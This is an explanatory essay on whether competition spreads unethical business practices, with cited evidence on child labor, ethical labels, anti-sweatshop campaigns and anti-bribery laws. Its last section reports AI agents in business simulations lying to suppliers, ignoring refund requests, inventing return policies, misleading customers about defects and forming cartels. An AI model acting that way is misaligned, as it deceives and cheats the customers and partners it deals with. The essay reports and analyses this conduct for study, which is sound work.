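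Kruger, Soares and Berthelon (2010), in *Household Choices of Child Labor and Schooling*, separated the effect of household wealth from that of coffee booms in Brazil's coffee regions between 1993 and 2003. Children in wealthier families worked less and went to school more. But when coffee production boomed, children in families of similar wealth worked more and went to school less. In the published version, Soares, Kruger and Berthelon (2012) report that the booms affected poor children most. A gold boom in Colombia also drew children out of school and into work, according to the International Economic Association's *Education during commodity booms in low-income countries*.

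Some studies find that richer households put more of their children to work, often because they own land or a business where the children can help. *The Luxury Axiom, the Wealth Paradox, and Child Labor* (Fan 2011) shows that this is compatible with Basu and Van's assumptions. In Vietnam in 1993, children in the richest fifth of households were more likely to work in a family business than those in the poorest fifth, but much less likely to work overall.

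Losing income has a clearer effect on child labor than gaining it. The International Cocoa Initiative's *The effects of income* reviews studies of sudden changes in family income. Of 16 studies of losses, 13 found clear increases in child labor, but only four of 11 studies of gains found clear reductions. Child labor could rise in booms, because children can earn more, and in slumps, because families need the money.

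These findings are consistent with Shleifer's argument, which is about lasting growth rather than booms. But they suggest that the early years of growth may be the worst for children, if jobs for them appear before their parents become much richer. Edmonds raised this possibility for Vietnam, where small businesses were spreading by the time he wrote.

### The global count

The International Labour Organization and UNICEF estimate that about 138 million children were in child labor in 2024, 54 million of them in hazardous work. The number was 246 million in 2000, according to UNICEF's *Child Labour*. It rose between 2016 and 2020, then fell by more than 20 million by 2024, according to UNICEF's *Despite progress, child labour still affects 138 million children globally* (2025). More than half of the children in child labor in 2024 were under 12. The International Cocoa Initiative notes that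 sub-Saharan Africa strongly influences the overall trend. The 2024 estimates come from national surveys that represent about 60% of the world's children.

The world missed its target of ending child labor by 2025. The number of child laborers has fallen by an average of about 2.4% a year since 2000, and at that rate some 74 million children would still be working in 2050.

Growth's share of the decline in child labor is hard to measure because many countries also built schools, passed laws and gave poor families money at the same time. The estimates of about three fifths for Vietnam and a third for India come from two fast-growing countries in the 1990s, so they may not apply elsewhere. Growth doesn't guarantee a decline, since the number of working children rose between 2016 and 2020 although the world economy grew for most of those years.

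### Do richer societies have better ethics?

Shleifer's third step is the hardest to test. Higher incomes could explain most of the change in Vietnam without any improvement in ethics, since parents who had always wanted their children in school could send them once they had more money.

People's values might also change because their conduct does. Basu and Van discuss the economist Albert Hirschman's suggestion that much of what people consider immoral depends on what they are used to. If children stopped working for some years, perhaps because of a ban, parents might come to think child labor wrong whatever their income. Richer societies could then have stricter views about child labor partly because they have had less of it.

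A change in ethics also changes which practices count as unethical. An employer who hires from a despised minority is no longer considered unethical once the prejudice fades, though his conduct is the same. A richer society may start to condemn things it once accepted, as many societies have done with child labor. Unethical practices could then appear to become more common even as people behaved better.

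### Why would competition stop winning?

Shleifer expects growth to strengthen moral appeals and regulation, but growth doesn't give competitive firms the excess profits they lack today. However rich a country becomes, new firms keep entering, which holds the price of goods such as shoes close to the cost of making them.

Growth might even make it easier for scrupulous owners to leave. Dan would rather close his workshop than hire a child, and he has more reason to close it if he can earn a good salary elsewhere. The trade would then be left to owners who don't mind child labor.

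The best reply is that growth can reduce these practices without changing owners, because it changes the people they deal with. Suppose workers' productivity and pay both rise to two and a half times their old level. Hiring children still saves $2 on a pair of shoes, but customers and taxpayers are richer. Before the growth, customers paid an ethical premium of 60 cents and the expected penalty was 20 cents, so the two offset only 80 cents of the saving. If both grow in line with income, they now offset all $2. With any further growth, hiring children loses money, and competition works against it.

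Under these assumptions, the change would take about 46 years if incomes grew by 2% a year, and about 15 years at Vietnam's pace. Until then, competition would keep favoring child labor, even as customers and governments became steadily more willing to pay. Whether real premiums and penalties grow like this is an open question, and the answer may be different for each.

Parents' incomes matter as well, because a workshop cannot hire children whose parents earn enough to keep them at home, whatever its owner thinks of child labor. The evidence from Vietnam and India supports this part of the reply best.

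One weakness in the reply is that the customers and the children often live in different countries. Growth in a rich country may make its shoppers more willing to pay for shoes made by adults, but it does little for parents in a poor one. As wages rise in one country, shoe companies can also move production to another where families are still poor enough to need their children's pay.

### Earnings manipulation in rich countries

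Child labor declines with growth largely because it depends on parents being poor, but other practices don't depend on poverty. Shleifer's evidence on inflated earnings comes from the United States, one of the richest countries, during a boom. Companies posted on their websites earnings figures that ignored standard accounting rules, and some assumed higher returns on their pension funds to make their profits look better. The executives could have afforded to be honest. If ethical conduct is a normal good, they should have been among the people most willing to pay for it.

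Growth may help in other ways, since a rich country can afford better auditors and regulators. But it also increases the reward for cheating. In the earlier example, an inflated share price moved about $45 million from new investors to old ones. If the company and the sum it raises are both ten times as large, the same exaggeration moves about $450 million. The executives' scruples would have to grow as fast as the reward to keep restraining them.

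## Will customers pay enough to keep ethical firms in business?

Customers can keep an ethical workshop open by paying more for its shoes. If rivals who hire children have driven the price down to their own cost of $8 a pair, the ethical premium, *m*, has to cover the full cost saving from hiring children, *k*, which is $2 a pair.

If customers pay only part of the extra cost of hiring adults, the owner has to pay the rest. With a premium of $1.50 a pair, refusing to hire children costs him 50 cents a pair. When ordinary shoes sell for $9, he can still earn 50 cents a pair with adult workers, half of what he could earn with children. When they sell for $8, he loses 50 cents a pair and has to find the money elsewhere or close. A partial premium therefore protects only an owner who has rents or another income.

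Customers must also be able to tell which workshops refuse unethical practices, so Dan needs a label or a trusted brand to help them find his shoes.

Shleifer doubts that enough shoppers care, at least in the short run. Surveys suggest he is too pessimistic, but people's actual purchases support his view more.

### What shoppers say and what they buy

In a 1999 survey, 76% of Americans said they would pay $25 for a $20 garment if it was certified as not made in a sweatshop. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, by Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, cites this and similar results. In 2006, more than 75% of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents more per pound for Fair Trade coffee, whose certifiers guarantee farmers a minimum price and forbid child labor. Yet a few years later, Fair Trade coffee had only a little over 3% of the American retail coffee market. The gap may arise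 because people give pollsters answers that make them look good.

Hainmueller and colleagues ran two experiments in 26 New England stores of a grocery chain in 2008 and 2009. They used the chain's two best-selling Fair Trade coffees, which shoppers scooped from bins. For four weeks, half of the stores put a Fair Trade label on the bins, while the other half used a similar label with only the brand name. Then the stores swapped. Sales were about 10% higher with the Fair Trade label. Because the price was the same either way, this suggests that shoppers liked the label, but not that they would have paid extra for it.

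In the second experiment, the prices of both coffees went up by $1 a pound, and a label linked the increase to Fair Trade. Sales of the French Roast held steady when its price rose from $11.99 to $12.99. Sales of the cheaper blend fell by about 30% when its price rose from $10.99 to $11.99, and many of its buyers seem to have switched to the only other coffee at $10.99.

Earlier discounts suggest that, without such a label, each 1% increase in price would cut sales of either coffee by about 4%. At that rate, the French Roast should have lost about a third of its sales, so its buyers apparently did pay for ethics. But the data are compatible with anything from a 13% fall in its sales to an 18% rise. The stores also served unusually well-educated areas, where more than a quarter of people had a graduate degree.

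Fair Trade is mainly about farmers, so a label about factory conditions would be closer to the shoe example. Hiscox and Smyth's *Is There Consumer Demand for Fair Labor Standards?* reports that such a label had a substantial positive effect on sales of towels and candles in a New York store. Hainmueller and colleagues point out that the experiment compared different brands, so other differences between them may have affected sales.

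### Does the premium reach the workshop?

An 8% premium can cover the extra cost of making shoes without child labor, because shoppers pay it on the shop's price, which also covers shipping, rent and advertising. Child labor saves $2 a pair, a quarter of what it costs to make the pair with child labor. If the pair sells for $50, that saving is only 4% of the price, and an 8% premium brings in $4.

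The coffee figures are similar. Fair Trade importers paid farmers 20 cents a pound more than the market price, while the French Roast buyers paid an extra dollar. Before the experiment, the chain hadn't charged more for Fair Trade coffee, and neither had most large American retailers. The certifiers say the extra cost can be small enough for a retailer to absorb.

So the shoppers who care may well pay enough to cover the saving. But they pay the retailer, and the workshop has to pay the adult wages. If the retailer can choose among dozens of workshops, it can keep the $4 and buy from the cheapest one. Fair Trade avoids this problem by requiring importers to pay the farmers more.

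### Laboratory markets and average premiums

Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, created a laboratory market in which the cheaper way to make a product harmed people outside the market and a more expensive way reduced the harm. In Switzerland, many buyers and sellers kept choosing the less harmful product, which sold for a higher price. This is better evidence against Shleifer's pessimism than a survey would be, because buyers spent real money. But they knew exactly which product did more harm, which shoppers rarely do.

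It is less certain that the premium grows with income, as Shleifer hopes. Bartling, Valero and Weber found that raising buyers' incomes in the laboratory increased the share of socially responsible purchases. Hainmueller and colleagues compared shoppers in richer and poorer areas, but their results were inconclusive.

Food has the largest body of research. *To label or not to label?* (Andreani, Tur-Cardona and colleagues, 2026) found that people would pay 29% more on average for food with a sustainability label. This average combines 1,065 estimates from 173 papers (Ingredients Network, *Which sustainability-related labels are consumers willing to pay a premium for?*, 2025). The average premium ranges from 12% for carbon emissions labels to 59% for animal welfare labels. It is a smaller percentage for more expensive products and, surprisingly, for more educated shoppers, who may trust labels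 less.

There are two reasons not to apply the 29% to shoes. First, *On the willingness to pay for food sustainability labelling* (Piracci, 2024) reports that social issues tend to matter less to buyers than other kinds of sustainability. Second, willingness to pay isn't the same as paying. *A Meta-Analysis Assessing the Effectiveness of Demand-Side Interventions for Sustainable Food Consumption* covers only studies of actual or financially rewarded behavior, and it reports small average effects from attempts to change what people eat. Green Queen's *Eco-Labels Aren't As Effective As We Think* describes a review of 49 studies in which climate labels had a small to moderate effect on purchases. That effect shrank when the reviewers adjusted for journals' preference for positive results.

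Shoppers accept an ethical premium more readily when they get slightly less of a product for the usual price instead of paying more, according to research summarized by Toronto Metropolitan University. This could help firms that sell goods like coffee by weight, but not firms that sell shoes.

### A small ethical market beside an unchanged one

Shoppers differ in how much extra they will pay for ethically made goods, so this premium can protect some ethical firms without changing what the rest do. Suppose 100,000 people each buy one pair of shoes a year. Of these, 10,000 would pay up to $3 extra for shoes made only by adults, and the rest would pay nothing extra. Each workshop makes 1,000 pairs a year, and a label that everyone trusts identifies the workshops that employ only adults.

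Ordinary shoes sell for $8. Labeled shoes might sell for $11 at first, but competition among the labeled workshops brings the price down to $10. Ten workshops then employ adults and 90 employ children. Dan can stay in business as one of the ten, and the customers who care get shoes made by adults. But an eleventh ethical workshop would have no customers, so its owner would have to hire children or close.

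A high average premium doesn't stop workshops from hiring children. In this example, the average shopper would pay 30 cents extra. If the 10,000 who care would pay $25 extra instead of $3, the average would rise to $2.50, more than the cost saving, but 90 workshops would still hire children.

Fair Trade coffee had nearly 20% of the specialty coffee market but only about 3% of the whole retail coffee market. Shoppers who kept buying the French Roast paid for ethical production, while many who bought the cheaper blend did not.

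Splitting the market between ethical firms and others might not reduce child labor at all, because the other firms could still have jobs for every child, as in Basu and Van's model.

The ethical market would grow if child labor saved firms less money. If hiring children saved 50 cents a pair instead of $2, people who would pay 50 cents extra but not $2 would buy labeled shoes too. Making adult workers more productive would reduce the saving, so it might expand the ethical market as much as persuading shoppers to care.

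### How labels and audits fail

Shoppers can see a shoe's color before they buy it and find out afterwards whether it is comfortable, but they never find out who made it. Economists use the term "credence attribute" for a quality that buyers can't check even after the purchase. Hainmueller and colleagues point out that a firm can advertise the better conditions it has paid for, but its rivals can make the same claim without spending the money.

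A workshop that hires children could put a false label on its shoes, sell them for $9 and make $1 a pair. Dan can't sell for less than $10, so he loses his customers even if they would have paid him more. He also loses out when customers distrust labels. Someone who would pay $3 extra for a reliable label, but thinks half the labels are false, may pay only about $1.50 extra, which doesn't cover his extra costs. Honest sellers then leave the market, as in Akerlof's model of used cars.

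Independent inspection can help. Fair Trade certifiers visit producers, examine contracts and track goods to the shop. But the threat of losing a label, like the threat of a child labor scandal, does little to deter a firm with thin profits. Suppose labeled shoes sell for $10.50 and ordinary ones for $8, and an owner plans to stay in business for ten years. With adult workers he makes 50 cents a pair, or $5 over the ten years for each pair he sells annually. If he secretly hires children and keeps the label, he makes $2.50 a pair and reaches $5 in two years. Cheating is therefore more profitable unless inspectors are likely to catch him within two years.

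Competition among the labeled workshops makes this worse. If it lowers their price to $10, an honest owner makes no profit and so has none to lose from losing the label. The ethical part of the market then needs stricter inspection than before.

When a factory chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has an incentive to be lenient, because a strict one may lose the work to a more lenient competitor. New York's garages had the same incentive. Even a conscientious auditor can miss children who stay home on the day of an announced visit or who work for a subcontractor the auditor never sees.

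Honest labels can also be too numerous to be useful. *Can a meta sustainability label facilitate more sustainable consumer choices?* (Torma and Thøgersen, 2023) describes complaints that sustainability labels confuse shoppers because there are too many, and they are often similar, complicated or ambiguous. One proposed solution is a single label that summarizes the others. A label that shoppers trust may still do little for the people it is meant to help. Hainmueller and colleagues describe the evidence on whether Fair Trade benefits farmers as crude, because researchers had mostly relied on case studies or on farmers who had chosen to join.

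### Campaigns against famous brands

Activists can put pressure on a firm even if few shoppers study labels. They publicly link the firm to a practice that most people condemn, and it has to weigh the cost of stopping against the cost of bad publicity. By Shleifer's argument, this pressure should work best on firms with rents, such as Nike.

Harrison and Scorse (2004), in *Moving Up or Moving Out?*, examined campaigns against low pay and poor conditions in Indonesia in the 1990s. The United States was also threatening to withdraw trade privileges, and the Indonesian government responded by doubling the minimum wage in real terms. The increase applied to all manufacturers, whereas activists concentrated on textiles, clothing and footwear. Harrison and Scorse could therefore estimate the campaigns' effect by comparing foreign-owned and exporting plants in those industries with similar plants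 in others.

Between 1990 and 1996, unskilled workers' real wages rose 10% to 20% more in the industries targeted by anti-sweatshop activists. Targeted plants were more likely to close, but the survivors hired enough people to make up for the lost jobs. Other changes in these industries might explain part of the difference, although Harrison and Scorse adjusted for several, including output and technology. The published version, *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse 2010), also reports that profits and investment fell and that the closures were among smaller plants.

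These results fit Shleifer's view fairly well. Some firms paid the higher wages out of their profits, while small plants, which probably had less profit to spare, were more likely to close. But he may underestimate how far a campaign can reach. Many of the gains went to workers in factories that sold to famous brands, so a brand's rents can protect workers at suppliers that earn no rents themselves.

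A brand can also protect its reputation by buying elsewhere. In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, many of them garment workers. Activists and journalists named 29 international retailers that had bought clothes from factories in the building, according to the Paris School of Economics' *The effect of the Rana Plaza collapse on multinational firms' imports* (2021).

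Koenig and Poncet (2022), in *The effects of the Rana Plaza collapse on the sourcing choices*, used monthly French customs records to compare the named retailers with other importers. The named retailers' total imports didn't fall, which suggests that their customers didn't abandon them. Their imports from Bangladesh fell relative to other importers', while their imports from four countries closer to France rose. Econlife's *The Rana Plaza Collapse* (2023) lists the four as Morocco, Poland, Portugal and Turkey.

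An earlier comparison of countries, *Social responsibility scandals and trade* (Koenig and Poncet, 2019), found that imports from Bangladesh were disrupted more where activists had run more campaigns against national retailers. Yet Bangladesh's total clothing exports to these markets kept growing, because other buyers kept ordering. A Bangladeshi factory owner who had spent money on safety could have lost orders from the named brands along with everyone else, and the remaining buyers had less reputation at stake.

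## When does law enforcement stop the practice from spreading?

Activists can pressure brands with a reputation to lose, but a law can also reach the workshops that sell to everyone else. To stop child labor in the shoe example, the state has to make the expected penalty, *f*, larger than the $2 a pair that child labor saves, for every workshop that competes for the same customers.

### A law for every workshop, or only for some

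Suppose 100 workshops each make 1,000 pairs of shoes a month. All of them hire children, and shoes sell for $8 a pair. The government then bans child labor and sets a fine of $30,000, and inspectors have a one-in-ten chance each month of catching an owner who still hires children. The expected fine is $3 a pair, which raises the cost of making shoes with children to $11 a pair, compared with $10 with adults. Every owner therefore hires adults, and customers pay $10 a pair instead of $8. The owners are no worse off, because competition left them no profit before the ban either. Dan, who closed his workshop because he would never hire a child, can reopen it.

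Now suppose the inspectors visit only the city. A pair costs city owners $10 to make and country owners $8. If the country workshops can expand, they bring the price back down to $8 and the city workshops close. Just as many children work as before, and the owners who obeyed the law have lost their businesses.

The outcome is better if the country workshops can't expand. Shoppers still need the city's 50,000 pairs, so the price has to stay at $10 and the city workshops survive with adult workers. But the country owners earn $2 a pair by breaking the law, which gives them a strong reason to find more space and more children.

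Enforcement can also be the same for every firm but too weak to stop the practice. If the fine is $10,000, the expected penalty is $1 a pair, only half of what child labor saves. The law then works like a tax on child labor, raising money for the state while firms keep employing children.

Corrupt inspectors weaken the penalty further. If an inspector who catches an owner will take a $5,000 bribe instead of imposing the $30,000 fine, the expected penalty falls from $3 a pair to 50 cents. Bribery then protects child labor, and both are among Shleifer's five practices.

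### What the Staffordshire potters asked for

Twenty-six Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, sent the government the 1863 petition that Marx quoted. *Bill 55 second reading*, in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, contains the 1864 speech in which Henry Bruce, the minister responsible for education, described the petition to the House of Commons as he proposed a law covering potteries and several other trades. The firms had said that working so young stunted children's growth and left many of them ignorant, and that an agreement among manufacturers would fail because "a portion only of the employers" would consent to it.

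The 26 firms were a small part of the trade. An official commission counted 180 pottery factories in North Staffordshire, according to *Scriven's Report on Child Labour in the pottery industry in 1840*, a local history page that also covers later inquiries. About 4,500 of the 30,000 workers were children under 13. Bruce said they generally worked 11 or 12 hours a day under the best masters and sometimes 13 or 14 under the worst. Some carried newly molded clay into stoves heated to between 120 and 130 degrees.

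In the words Bruce quoted, the potters don't mention competition. They may have meant only that the employers who refused to sign would carry on as before. It was Marx who blamed competition. Charles Adderley, who represented Staffordshire potters in Parliament, came close to the same idea when he called the Factory Act "a protection of the good manufacturer against the bad."

The long hours had causes besides competition between firms. Workmen employed many of the boys, and some of these men idled at the start of the week and then kept the boys late to make up the work. An earlier commission had reported that a boy earned the same for 16 hours as for 12, and that manufacturers were afraid to intervene because the men might riot.

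The manufacturers also disagreed with the government about which law they wanted. Bruce's bill would extend the Factory Acts, under which younger children divided their time between work and school. Several MPs said the manufacturers preferred the rules for mines, which kept out most children under ten but let older ones work full time. Under the mining rules, a boy of ten or eleven needed a schoolmaster's certificate that he could read and write, but school inspectors reported that boys who could barely do either obtained one. So firms that sincerely wanted regulation could still argue for a version that was easier to comply with. William Copeland, a manufacturer in the House, asked for a stricter law that would bar children under ten and limit the rest to seven and a half hours a day.

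The Factory Acts covered the potteries from 1864, according to the BBC's *Children in Staffordshire's potteries*.

A law against sending boys up chimneys had much less effect. In July 1863 the Earl of Shaftesbury, a longtime campaigner for children's protection, told the House of Lords that people in country districts broke it openly. He estimated, according to Hansard, that 2,000 boys still climbed chimneys, some as young as five. He blamed magistrates who refused to impose the penalties, and owners of houses and mills who insisted on boys even though a machine could do the work. He believed London, with about three million people, had only one or two climbing boys.

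The uneven enforcement didn't ruin the London sweeps who used machines, because sweeps in distant towns couldn't take their customers. A country sweep who wanted to obey the law was worse off, because his rivals risked almost nothing by using boys and his customers preferred boys to machines.

### Safety inspections in California

California's safety regulators choose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random, which lets researchers measure the effect of inspections. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulators had not chosen. After an inspection, injury rates fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (plausible range about 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (plausible range about 8% to 51%).

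Levine and colleagues found no evidence that the inspected firms cut jobs, lost sales, became less creditworthy or closed more often.

The regulators chose which firms to inspect at random, but the researchers didn't have the list they chose from, so they built their comparison group by matching firms on industry and region. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the chosen firms they visited. For these reasons, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review that shares the study's title, rates the evidence of causation as moderate. The reviewers were reassured that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

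Inspected firms had to compete with uninspected ones, so if safety had cost them much, they should have suffered like the city workshops. They may have suffered a little, since a study of this size could miss a small loss of sales or jobs. Or the improvements may have paid for themselves. Levine (2012) told Congress that these inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. If that is right, neglecting safety saved firms almost nothing or even cost them money, and the inspectors were correcting carelessness rather than countering competitive pressure. The study is good evidence that a capable regulator can change what firms do, but it is weaker evidence about a practice like child labor in the shoe example, which cuts a firm's costs by a fifth.

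### Why India's ban may have increased child labor

India's Child Labour (Prohibition and Regulation) Act of 1986 barred children under 14 from a list of occupations that included mining, construction and making matches. It largely exempted farming, and it let families employ their own children in family businesses. An employer who broke the law faced three months to a year in prison, a fine of 10,000 to 20,000 rupees, or both.

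A weak ban can increase child labor because employers can pass the expected penalty on to the children by lowering their wages. Suppose a family needs $4 a day, the parents earn $3 and one child earns $1. After the ban, employers who might have to pay a fine or a bribe offer children 60 cents. The family now needs two children at work to reach $4.

Falling wages also weaken the ban's effect on employers. Suppose the $10 cost of a pair of shoes includes $4 of adult wages, and child labor cuts the wage bill to $2. An expected penalty, *f*, of $1 a pair would halve the saving from child labor if children's pay stayed the same. But if their pay falls by $1 a pair, the saving returns to $2 and the children bear the penalty. If children would work for nothing, *f* would have to exceed the whole $4 of adult wages to make them cost more than adults. Children's pay wouldn't fall that far if they could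 earn something elsewhere, but the penalty may still have to be well above $2.

Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li (2015), in *Perverse Consequences of Well-Intentioned Regulation*, looked for this effect in national surveys from 1983, 1987–88 and 1993–94. Child labor was falling throughout the period, so they asked whether it fell by less among the children the ban covered. Children aged 10 to 13 became 2.6 percentage points more likely to work relative to those aged 14 to 17, a large change given that only about 12% of the younger group had worked before the ban. Most of the relative increase was in occupations the law allowed, but a small part was in banned ones.

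This comparison has weaknesses. The researchers had only one survey from before the ban, and the younger group might have changed differently from the older group even without the ban. When they compared only 13-year-olds with 14-year-olds, the difference was much smaller and no longer statistically significant.

Their preferred method compares children of the same age, some with a sibling under 14 and some with an older sibling. If the ban cut the wages of children under 14, a 12-year-old whose working sibling was 13 would come from a family that lost income, while a 12-year-old whose sibling was 15 would not. After the ban, children aged 10 to 13 with a sibling under 14 became 0.9 percentage points more likely to work, relative to those with an older sibling. That is an increase of about 8% on the earlier rate. This estimate is smaller than the first but harder to explain in other ways.

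The increase was largest where the banned industries employed more people and where inspections were more likely. Both patterns are consistent with employers passing the cost of the ban on to children. Children's wages also fell relative to adults', although this could partly reflect a change in which children were working.

The ban's effect on families' welfare is less clear. The 2015 draft of Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li's *Perverse Consequences of Well Intentioned Regulation* reported that households owned slightly less after the ban and concluded that it had left them worse off. The published version (2020) reports no economically meaningful change in assets or calories, but it does find that younger children became less likely to attend school.

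Employers could also get around the law. Factories could hire adults to take work home to their children, and a false age certificate cost 100 rupees. Between 2002 and 2008, after the study period, Indian officials carried out more than three million inspections and found about 163,000 violations. They prosecuted about 45,500 cases and won about 8,700 convictions, or roughly one for every 19 violations. At that rate, even the maximum fine of 20,000 rupees meant an expected penalty of about 1,070 rupees per violation found, leaving aside prison and bribes.

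The results don't show that every ban backfires, because this one covered only part of the economy and few employers who broke it faced punishment. Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that if workers can move freely between trades, a ban on child labor in some trades moves the children to others, while adults take the children's old jobs. Child labor increases only if something stops adults from taking those jobs, such as a lack of skills or connections in the trade.

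### Was Shleifer too pessimistic?

Shleifer is doubtful about regulation partly because corruption and child labor have survived. But a law could halve a practice and still leave a great deal of it. Judging a law's effect requires comparing how common the practice is with how common it would have been without the law, which Levine and colleagues and Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to estimate.

The Indian evidence supports his view that regulation works badly where the state's powers are limited. It also suggests that a ban could increase the practice, a possibility he doesn't raise.

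Britain's factory laws are the best counterexample in this section. Britain was much poorer in the 1860s than it is today, yet Bruce told the Commons that MPs who had once opposed the laws for textile mills now admitted they had been wrong. He was promoting his own bill, but Adderley, who called that bill slovenly, agreed that the former opponents had admitted this. Employers had warned that small, scattered workplaces would be impossible to inspect and that there would be too few children to do the work. Bruce said neither had been a problem in the textile districts. These were politicians' impressions rather than measurements, and rising incomes may have made the laws easier to enforce.

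Bruce also mentioned that pottery firms in Glasgow and Newcastle had replaced some of the children's work with machinery. Shleifer doesn't consider this possibility. If a law makes every owner look for a substitute for child labor and they find a cheap one, employing children saves less money. A modest penalty that was once too weak may then be enough to deter it.

### Rivals in other countries

A national law doesn't bind foreign workshops that sell in the same markets. British potters faced this problem after Parliament regulated them. In May 1900, according to Hansard (1900), an MP named Coghill asked the Home Secretary to control or exclude china and earthenware from countries that didn't protect their workers. The Home Secretary, Sir Matthew White Ridley, declined because the same reasoning would apply to every other import.

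#### The American law against foreign bribery

American companies have made a similar complaint about bribery. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 forbids them to bribe foreign officials, and for years their rivals in other rich countries faced no such ban. In 1997 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and several other governments signed a convention promising to outlaw such bribes too. More competitors then faced the same rule, though some governments have rarely enforced it.

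On February 10, 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening new investigations under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act for 180 days while it reviewed its policy. He argued that excessive enforcement harmed American competitiveness. In June 2025 the department issued new guidelines, which allow new cases but tell prosecutors to consider whether identifiable American companies lost business because of the bribery. The order didn't repeal the Act, which only Congress can do.

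This theory partly supports the president's argument. If an American bidder expects a heavy penalty for bribing and a foreign bidder expects none, the American is in the same position as a city workshop. This is most plausible when the foreign bidder comes from a country outside the convention, such as China.

Opponents of the pause point out that the Act also covers many foreign companies, including those that list their shares in the United States. Siemens, the German engineering company, paid American authorities about $800 million in 2008. Weaker enforcement therefore lowers the expected penalty for some of the rivals that American companies complain about. Opponents add that the Act gives companies a good excuse to refuse when an official demands money, and that other governments may relax their enforcement if the United States does. So far, Britain, France and Switzerland have moved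 the other way, announcing a joint anti-bribery task force in March 2025.

Relaxing the law also doesn't help an American company that refuses to bribe, because it still loses the contract. It does help companies that are willing to bribe, but not for long. Once every bidder pays, a bribe no longer gives any of them an advantage, and the officials keep the money.

#### Europe's rules for supply chains

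The European Union has adopted a rule close to what Coghill wanted. Its 2024 Forced Labour Regulation, which applies from December 2027, bans the sale of goods made with forced labor, wherever they were made and whatever the size of the seller. This puts every rival in the European market under one rule, so an honest importer shouldn't lose customers by obeying it. But European officials can't freely inspect factories abroad, so the expected penalty may be small for the suppliers that use the most forced labor. Those suppliers can also sell their goods in other markets.

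A separate law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, requires large companies to look for and address human rights and environmental abuses in their supply chains. The 2024 version covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in annual sales. Many businesses and several governments objected that the paperwork would make European companies less competitive, and that large companies would pass much of it on to small suppliers. In December 2025 EU lawmakers agreed to raise the thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion and to give companies until July 2029 to comply. Companies do not yet have to comply with either law.

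Defenders of the original directive replied that it also covered foreign companies with large sales in Europe, so European companies wouldn't bear the cost alone, at least in their home market. They also have a point about the new, higher thresholds, under which a clothing company with 6,000 employees has to check its suppliers while a rival with 4,000 can buy from the same factories without checking. The higher thresholds concentrate the duty on the companies most likely to have the rents to pay for it, but they also leave more of those companies' competitors free to undercut them.

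## What have AI agents done when they ran competing businesses?

An AI agent is a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that can use tools like email and a bank account to carry out long tasks. Researchers have put AI agents in charge of vending machines, shops and coffee companies, mostly in simulations but sometimes in the real world. Some of the agents cheated customers, lied to suppliers or formed cartels. Only some of this conduct is relevant to Shleifer's argument, which is about practices that cut a firm's costs.

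Suppose an agent sells drinks from a vending machine, and one sale in 50 leads to a justified request for a $2.50 refund. Ignoring every request saves an average of 5 cents a drink. If the agent also lies to a wholesaler and gets the price of a drink cut from $1 to 60 cents, it saves another 40 cents. Rivals that pay refunds and tell the truth have higher costs, just as a shoe workshop that employs only adults has higher costs than one that employs children.

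Price-fixing, by contrast, isn't evidence that competition makes conduct worse, because agents that fix prices are avoiding competition. If four agents agree to charge $3 a drink and one then charges $2.50, it has deceived its rivals, but its customers pay less.

| Conduct | What the firm gains | Does it bear on the theory? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring refund requests | Lower costs | Yes |
| Lying to suppliers | Lower costs | Yes |
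| Fixing prices with rivals | Higher prices | No, because it replaces competition |
| Misleading customers about a product | More sales | Partly, because it wins customers without cutting costs |
| Faking sales to meet a target | Better-looking results | Partly, because it resembles Shleifer's case of inflated earnings |

Few of these experiments compare agents that have rivals with agents that don't. Without that comparison, an experiment can't test whether competition spreads unethical practices, even if its agents adopt one that cuts costs.

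### A simulated year of vending machines

Much of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI models by giving them businesses to run. In its Vending-Bench simulation, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, finding suppliers, setting prices and answering complaints. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) describes the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which usually four agents run machines at the same location and sell to the same customers. They can email one another, trade, and see each other's prices. An agent goes out of business if it fails to pay a $2 daily fee for ten days in a row.

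Agents seem to cheat even without rivals. Claude World, a website about the AI company Anthropic's models, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier it was a loyal customer that bought from nobody else, although it had ordered from other suppliers. The supplier cut its price by 40%. This apparently happened in the single-player version. In its review of the year, the model listed avoiding refunds among its successful strategies and estimated that this had saved hundreds of dollars.

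Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes a study of 20 models by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, who worked with Andon Labs. Some agents ran a machine alone, while others shared a market with three rivals. Their instructions neither encouraged nor forbade misconduct. Agents told customers that defects were normal variation and invented company policies to avoid processing returns. Three agents formed a cartel, which broke up when one discovered that another was undercutting the agreed prices.

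The simulation also charged agents for the text they processed, so considering a complaint cost money even if the agent rejected it. Some agents stopped weighing each refund request and dismissed most of them, often without review. Soltes says the misconduct was deliberate. But according to Li and colleagues, the study gives examples of misconduct without measuring how common it was, so it can't show whether agents with rivals refused more refunds than agents working alone.

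### Did cheating help agents win?

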